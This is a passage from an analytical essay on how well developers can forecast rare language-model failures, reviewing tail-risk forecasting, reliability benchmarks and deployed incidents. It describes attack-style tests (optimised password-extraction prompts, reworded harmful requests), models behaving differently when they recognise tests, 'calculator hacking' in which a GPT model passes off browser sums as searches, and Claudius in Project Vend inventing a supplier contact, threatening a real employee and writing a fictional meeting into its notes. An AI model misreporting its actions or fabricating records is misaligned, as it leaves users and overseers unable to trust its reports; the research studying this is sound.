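| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
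| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries designed to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 100,000 for each of 19 topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate.

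The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. On average the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

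The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the errors were at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least (1.7 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.5 orders of magnitude.

The method did better when Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose bad options, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions across many different instructions about its role. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But the advantage was smaller when no instruction in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, and those are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

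Harm can also become likely without any especially risky query. The chance of at least one bad answer among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 10,000 queries that each have a p of 0.01%, this comes to 63%.

### Kinds of query that the test missed

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers adapt and people find new uses for models. Edge cases are a particular problem for this assumption, since a small test may contain no relevant ones.

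Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. They split the error into three parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from the small sample, C arises when the highest scores don't follow a straight line, and G arises when the test happens to lack a rare, risky kind of query. G is never negative, so leaving out such a kind of query lowers the forecast.

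The main example is a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% contain text that an algorithm optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has a 0.9968^44 ≈ 87% chance of containing none of these optimised prompts, in which case the line describes only the moderate ones. A test of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one optimised prompt.

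Schwarzer and Niekum designed the game to cause this problem, but they also tested forecasts on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and there was no trend with model size. They divided the prompts into test and deployment sets at random, so a change in what users ask can't explain the low forecasts.

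A change in the distribution of queries would make these forecasts less reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the number of queries is large enough. A developer who checks that this month's traffic looks like last month's therefore learns little about this month's worst query.

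Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model rather than the forecasting formula, because a better formula won't help if common queries carry little information about rare ones. In training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the forecast's error. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak also fell enormously. A gentler version of the training improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts. The new prompts were of the same kinds as those in training, so an unfamiliar kind could still cause a surprise. But the models became more predictable without any new access to the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are unpredictable because their access is indirect.

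Measuring p is difficult when harmful answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make a less safe copy, in which harmful answers are more common. They then correct for the difference:

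p ≈ average of h(x) · P_original(x) / P_copy(x),

where x is an answer from the copy, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the two P's are the models' probabilities for that answer. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They used the method that needs less compute to measure how much wording matters. Another model reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safety training. For one question about spreading prejudice, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. So p for one wording is a poor guide to p for another.

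Yet Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case across a set of requests. They measured p for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to forecast the chance that the highest p among n of the remaining requests would exceed a given value. The forecasts were accurate, although the random split probably left most of the remaining requests with a close variant in the measured group. So even when a small change in wording greatly affects p for one request, the risk across many requests can be predictable.

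### What people expect a model to get right

Most users have no such statistics. They try a few questions and decide from the answers what else to trust the model with. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this inference. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

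For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model, BERT, could learn to predict the changes they did make. BERT predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

A better model can do worse if people draw the wrong conclusion from its successes. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tests both may trust A only with arithmetic and B with all three subjects. If the user asks B equally many questions on each subject, B gets a third wrong, while A, which is asked only arithmetic, gets none wrong, although B can answer everything that A can.

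To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that the answer will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99% confident in its answer has α = 99. At a threshold of 50% (α = 1), GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

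That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scores come from 500 pairs of questions and use BERT's predictions in place of people's confidence. When α is 99, wrong answers dominate the score, so it is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. That doubt was slightly under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability didn't help people anticipate its mistakes. People who use one model every day may learn how it tends to behave, which an experiment with a single earlier answer can't measure.

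In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders offer an explanation for such misjudgements. They argue that human errors cluster by subject. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's errors, they say, are spread more evenly across subjects, so it may be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They add that it states its wrong answers as confidently as its correct ones.

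In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that a language model can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same, whereas in people one skill often predicts similar skills. She connects this to models' lack of a body, curiosity and active engagement with the world. One of her examples is an Apple test that added irrelevant details to word problems, though ambiguous wording may have caused much of the drop in accuracy.

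Neither essay measures how errors are distributed, but several experiments described above found that errors cluster. Models failed most on constraints about physical presence, the taxi model got lost late in long rides, and the robot kept carrying the bowl to its usual place. These clusters don't match the school subjects or difficulty levels that people use to judge each other, so the errors would look random to a user even where a researcher could predict them.

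Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several ways and combining the answers. This should help when a model's errors change with the wording. It would not have helped the four Qwen3 models with the car wash question, because they favoured walking in every phrasing.

### When ordinary accuracy carries over

There is also evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can be very regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image classifiers, tested each one on pictures from its training distribution and on pictures from a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. After a standard rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line:

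z(new accuracy) ≈ c + m · z(ordinary accuracy),

where z converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For example, with m = 1 and c = −0.5, a classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy would score 69% on the new pictures, and one with 97.7% would score 93.3%.

Ordinary accuracy explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years, and over 99% on a newly collected version of a standard photograph test. Old and new types of classifier fell on the same line. Training on more data of the same kind moved a classifier up the line, improving its accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures too. For these changes in the data, this is evidence against step 4 of the access argument, but it is not evidence about text-only models.

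The pattern did not hold for a test of detecting tumours in tissue samples. Classifiers that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on samples from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Underspecification can produce this kind of spread.

Later studies found more exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real data on which the models with better ordinary accuracy did worse on unfamiliar inputs. On such data, developers who choose the model with the best ordinary score will miss the most robust one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can cause such a reversal.

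A developer can sometimes tell in advance whether accuracy on unfamiliar inputs will have a linear relationship with accuracy on ordinary ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on ordinary and on unfamiliar inputs, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers for the unfamiliar ones. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement also followed one with the same slope. On the tumour test, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line.

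For language models, the evidence is less encouraging. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two model families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several out-of-distribution test sets during training on a task. After removing the part of each result that performance on ordinary inputs could explain, they found no consistent relation between results on different test sets. Whether results on two sets tended to rise together or move in opposite directions depended on the model. So a model that copes unusually well with one kind of unfamiliar input may not cope well with another.

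Even if the line fit perfectly, it would predict only a classifier's average performance, not which pictures it will get wrong. A change of hospital or camera also affects thousands of pictures in a similar way, whereas each rare situation is unusual in its own way.

### Predicting misbehaviour before a release

The most direct way to forecast how often a model will misbehave is to try it on what users ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a system that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Language-model graders count the bad replies. After the release, they count bad replies in real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can check the forecast.

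The company compared forecasts with results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 7 or 15. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and an older test was available for comparison. Forecasts from the replayed conversations were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

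For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to improve on. The method did better than the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers can reduce, and less of it to changes in what users asked.

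Replaying conversations can also reveal how a new model misbehaves. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have discovered it before release. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and replays are harder to recognise than traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but at least 99% of the transcripts from traditional tests.

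Developers can therefore now predict reasonably well how often a model will fail, provided that the failure is common enough and people keep using the model in similar ways. They can sometimes predict what the model will do, if they have found the habit behind a failure. It is much harder to predict whether the model will succeed on one particular odd request, because a change of wording can greatly affect the result.

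Even forecasts of how often a behaviour will occur fail in edge cases. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day. To estimate anything rarer, developers have to extrapolate or deliberately search for failures, and extrapolation tends to underestimate the rate when the test lacks the relevant kind of case.

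## Reliability across model sizes and generations

According to step 4 of the access argument, behaviour in edge cases should remain just as hard to predict when developers add parameters, data and computing power. Two statements by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, lead to opposite expectations about this.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether a system that learns to predict human text could do better than the people who wrote it. Sutskever thought it might, because predicting the next token well requires understanding the "underlying reality that led to the creation of the token" (Metacast's transcript). A good enough network, he said, could predict how an exceptionally wise person would act, even if no such person exists. On this view, models that predict better should also behave better in new situations.

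In November 2025 Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*). He described a chatbot that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. One of his explanations is that companies design training tasks with benchmark tests in mind. The resulting model is like a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and wins them, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. This explanation would apply equally to a model that could see and handle objects.

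The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a model that predicts well enough. A model can predict text well on average and still predict rare cases badly. To test step 4, we therefore have to look beyond average accuracy at whether a model gives the same result twice, whether it copes with small changes, and how bad its worst failures are.

### The strongest claims against scale

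Most sceptics say that scale won't solve the problem. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, says that it makes the problem worse: "Bigger language models are less reliable." The study compares models from three families with a stronger model, which serves as the standard. For each possible next token, the disagreement is

δ = log P(model) − log P(standard).

Averaged over the tokens the model might produce,

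average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

The first term measures how far the model is from the standard overall, and the second, the variance term, measures how much depends on which token it draws. Larger models knew more at the start of their answers, where the gap was up to seven times smaller. But the loss of knowledge during an answer grew by a factor of up to 39, and the variance term's share of the squared error rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

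The model itself also cannot detect the variance term. After a fabrication, the model's uncertainty subsided within one token, while the variance lasted up to 23 times longer. Semantic entropy, a common method of detecting fabrications from a model's uncertainty, triggered about 30% less often in this state, although the state contained nearly four times as many fabrications.

If this holds for current models, it would make individual failures harder to foresee. But the factors of 7 and 39 don't measure how many answers contained a false statement, and a very small number can grow 39-fold and still be small. The standard is also a stronger language model, so the comparison can't show that language models have stopped improving.

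Majumdar's reliability ceiling is the strongest claim of this kind that comes with a proof, but it covers only information missing from the input. The same theory includes a scaling law in which performance depends on whichever is scarcer, training data or model capacity, so adding the scarcer resource helps below the ceiling.

### Wrong answers where smaller models declined

The best-known evidence that larger models are less reliable is now two years old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that larger models often gave wrong answers to questions that smaller models declined to answer.

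This can happen while accuracy rises. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. A larger one answers 60 correctly, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. The larger model answers twice as many questions correctly, but someone who believes every answer would accept 35 wrong answers instead of 20.

Newer results are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally did this better up to 14 billion parameters. But the 32-billion version invented answers much more often, as did the largest Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion. In some cases these large models did worse than the smallest models in their families. Specialised training didn't reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, was better than the original at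 declining to answer, but specialised versions of Mistral were worse than the original Mistral.

The effect that Zhou and colleagues found can still occur, but increasing a model's size doesn't consistently produce it. Training probably matters more, and developers can deduct points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, without making a model smaller or adding visual input.

### Doing the same task five times

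The most detailed study of reliability over time is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Its first version tested agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025 and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

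Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They combined the results into three scores between 0 and 1:

- Consistency covers results, actions and costs. For results, a task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.
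- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Overall reliability is the average of the three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well on average.

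Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. According to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* by causaLens, a company that sells AI agents, accuracy on GAIA increased by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03, or one-seventh as fast. Kahn's *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (2026) also gives ratios of one-seventh and one-half, but assigns the one-seventh to customer service. That is probably a mix-up, since Rabanser and colleagues describe moderate gains on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, and barely any on GAIA. The final version of their study added newer models. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, these were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

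The tracker's scores for 15 agents show which parts of reliability go along with accuracy. The table compares three of the agents.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Same result when repeated | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
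| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The two rows about confidence measure different aspects of predictability. The more accurate agents estimate how often they fail much better, but the most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguishes its failures from its successes. In random pairs of one success and one failure, its confidence was higher for the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the most reliable agent is 75%, so not all capable models have this weakness.

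Within model families, larger models were more reliable on average, and were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. But smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to do a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Suppose one model never solves a task, its successor solves it half the time, and the next model always solves it. Their scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the second model scores lower than the first even though it is better at the task. This helps explain how an agent that solves only a sixth of its tasks can score 0.80. A flat trend in this score is therefore weak evidence that bigger models are more erratic.

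The study had other problems, some of which the final version fixes. The first version's formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five results weren't all the same, so its consistency scores were too low. Some agents could also find the answers to GAIA tasks in a file they could access or in copies online. A review on PREreview, which publishes reviews of new papers, questions the equal weights, the reliance on agents' own statements of confidence and the use of an AI judge to rate harm. The main limitation for the access argument is the choice of tasks, because neither test selects rare situations and a reworded instruction is a mild disturbance compared with a jack slipping on ice.

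Better models can also gain more in robustness than in accuracy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that tests subtle variations of each instruction. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% under the stricter score, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 13 percentage points to 48. They differ in more than size, but the result shows that one model can be much less sensitive to small changes in instructions than another.

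### Random errors and steady ones

An agent that fails two runs out of five may do so in the same way both times or in two different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's incoherence:

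incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.40 and a variance of 0.10. Its error is 0.50 and its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an error of 0.10 and an incoherence of 50%. The larger model has less error of both kinds, but a larger share of its error is random.

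Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. In all these models, incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. It was also higher when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a given question, though its accuracy was about the same.

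To measure the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did better on questions of every difficulty, and performance improved fastest on the hardest questions. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, because variance fell more slowly than bias. They call this trend on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing model size again reduced bias much faster than variance. They conclude that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps.

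The finding about long reasoning has more than one explanation. Hard questions take longer, so the incoherence may come from difficulty rather than length. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. The measure of incoherence also combines failures with different causes, such as losing track of a plan and guessing between two options. All the evidence on size in ordinary language models comes from one family, whose largest model is small by current standards.

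The results support part of step 3 of the access argument, because it is difficult to predict how a model will fail on hard questions. But they don't suggest that missing perception is the reason. When most of the error is variance, the average answer is close to correct, so the model seems to have the information but use it unevenly. Averaging several answers helps in that case. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias didn't change. For the larger model in the example above, averaging 16 answers would reduce variance from 0.05 to about 0.003 and incoherence from 50% to about 6%. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent can't average over repeated attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

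### Why mathematics improved so much faster

While reliability improved slowly, ability in some fields rose quickly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best model scored about 5% when the level was launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Models have improved more gradually at everyday office work. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by MIT researchers that success rates on text-based tasks rose by up to 11 percentage points a year. The researchers expect most models to do 80–95% of such tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2029, but think widespread automation may take longer where errors have serious consequences.

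Models' success in mathematics is strong evidence against one version of the access argument, in which models can only interpolate between examples they have seen. A research-level problem can be as rare as any edge case, so if rarity alone made models fail, they should fail at these problems too.

But mathematics differs from unusual everyday situations in two relevant ways. First, a mathematical problem, unlike the car wash question, includes all the information needed to solve it.

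Mathematical answers can also be checked. During training, a program can score millions of attempts without a person's help, so developers can produce practice material for situations that nobody has written about. Checking helps after training as well. If a model finds the right answer in only 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%,

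and a checker can pick out the right one. Someone who asks for advice about a strange noise from a gas boiler has no such checker and may act on the first answer.

The same arithmetic shows how ability differs from reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each run, has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 0.8^5 ≈ 33% chance of succeeding in all five. One success is usually enough in mathematics, because a proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it, but an airline needs its agent to handle every refund correctly.

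We should therefore expect progress in mathematics to carry over best to unusual situations that share these features, such as a rare software fault that a test can reproduce. Sutskever's example of the contest programmer is a reason not to assume that it carries over further. But newer models also did better on the impossible requests in SaliTrap, which have little to do with mathematics, so some improvement does reach everyday questions.

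### What it means for the problem to persist

The claim that unpredictable failures will persist is almost certainly right if it means only that the failure rate will never reach zero, but the same is true of doctors and pilots. Step 4 is the stronger claim that scale leaves the problem unchanged. To support it, we would need evidence that the failure rate in edge cases levels off well above zero or doesn't fall at all. The share of cases that a model has never seen shrinks as data grow, which counts against this claim. But some measures do stay flat, such as how closely models' associations with abstract words match people's.

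The number of failures can also stay the same while the failure rate falls. Suppose failures become a hundred times rarer, from one in a thousand queries to one in a hundred thousand, while use grows from 10 million queries a day to a billion. There are still 10,000 failures a day, so the company has as many complaints to deal with, even though each user encounters failures much less often.

How low the error rate must be depends on the task. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, compared agents' errors to compound interest, using the example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps. If every step must be right and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of success is 0.99^5000, or about one in 10^22. With an error rate of 0.001%, it is about 95%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better at either error rate.

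In *New Paper*, a summary of the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line extrapolation of their results, which they acknowledge would reach perfect reliability in about three years. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes equally long, reliability will keep improving but never be perfect.

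Rarer failures may also be harder to foresee individually. Someone whose assistant gets one in ten requests wrong soon learns which requests to avoid. If it fails once in a hundred thousand requests, most users will never see it fail and will probably stop checking its work.

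## Unusual situations met by systems in use

Most people learn of an assistant's rare failures only through posts about them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 such posts about AI agents, from sites including GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them by what went wrong. In 17.2% of them the agent did something destructive, and in 121 the harm was severe, meaning critical or impossible to undo. The site describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

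One well-documented report is enough to show that a failure can happen, and often how it happens. It can't show how often, because

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports,

and a collection of posts contains only the left-hand side. If the 121 severe cases came from a million sessions and every victim posted, the failure rate would be about one in 8,000. With a billion sessions it would be one in 8 million, and if only one victim in a hundred posted, it would be a hundred times higher than that. Odd failures probably also attract more posts than dull ones. So the four cases below are useful mainly for their details: what information the system had, and whether more contact with the world would have prevented the failure.

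### News from after the end of training

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, about it that morning. ChatGPT answered that it hadn't happened. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude at first gave a similar answer, but added that its knowledge ended in January 2025. Claude then searched the web and summarised the morning's events, listing ten news sources.

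The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so making the model larger could not have taught it about the raid. As with Majumdar's loose bolt, the model needed an observation from the day of the question. But that observation could come from other people's recent descriptions, such as the news articles that helped Claude.

ChatGPT could search too. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked it the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the centre's account of the test, says OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it attributes the change to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so the services search only when an automated system classifies a question as needing it.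 The companies don't disclose how that system works. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture. Its spokesman told WIRED that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which the article says can lead the service to use less computing power on an answer.

The comparison is based on single answers. ChatGPT might have searched on 3 January if WIRED had asked again, and by 5 January there was also far more news to find. But Claude found its ten sources on the first morning, so a lack of published information can't explain ChatGPT's denial. A user who knew when ChatGPT's training data ended could have predicted that it would have no information about the raid unless it searched, but would have found it much harder to predict whether it would search.

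Gemini 3 had a similar problem with the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, and it insisted that the year was 2024, the year its training data ended. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that when he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, it accused him of trying to trick it. The model had no internet connection at first. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

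The screenshots already contained the information the model lacked, so part of its difficulty was deciding which evidence to trust. Distrusting a screenshot isn't unreasonable, since a user can fake one and can't so easily fake the results of the model's own search. The model's confidence about the year is harder to justify. People always use a model after its training data end, usually by months, and a model could learn this from plenty of existing text. It should therefore expect that things have happened that it doesn't know about. Claude's first answer about Venezuela was wrong, but it mentioned the age of its information and led to a search.

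### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work. It had no camera, so almost everything it knew about the shop came as text.

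The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, so it sold many at a loss.

Missing information explains little of this, because Claudius had a search tool and could have checked the price of tungsten. In other cases, customers told it the relevant fact. One pointed out that Claudius was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get the same drink for free, but Claudius didn't change the price. Another questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again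 within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

Claudius behaved more strangely on 31 March and 1 April. It referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another supplier. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees reminded it that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, where security explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. After that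 it went back to running the shop.

A body or a camera might have made the mistake less likely, but Claudius's instructions had already told it that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical tasks for it. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. It mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Claudius was communicating through Slack, although its instructions had told it that it was using email.

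The discounts were also more predictable than the blazer episode. Claudius gave in to customers so regularly that anyone who had watched the shop for a week could have expected more discounts. Nobody had a reason to expect the blazer episode, which happened once, in one shop, with one model. We can infer almost nothing from it about how often other agents will do something similar.

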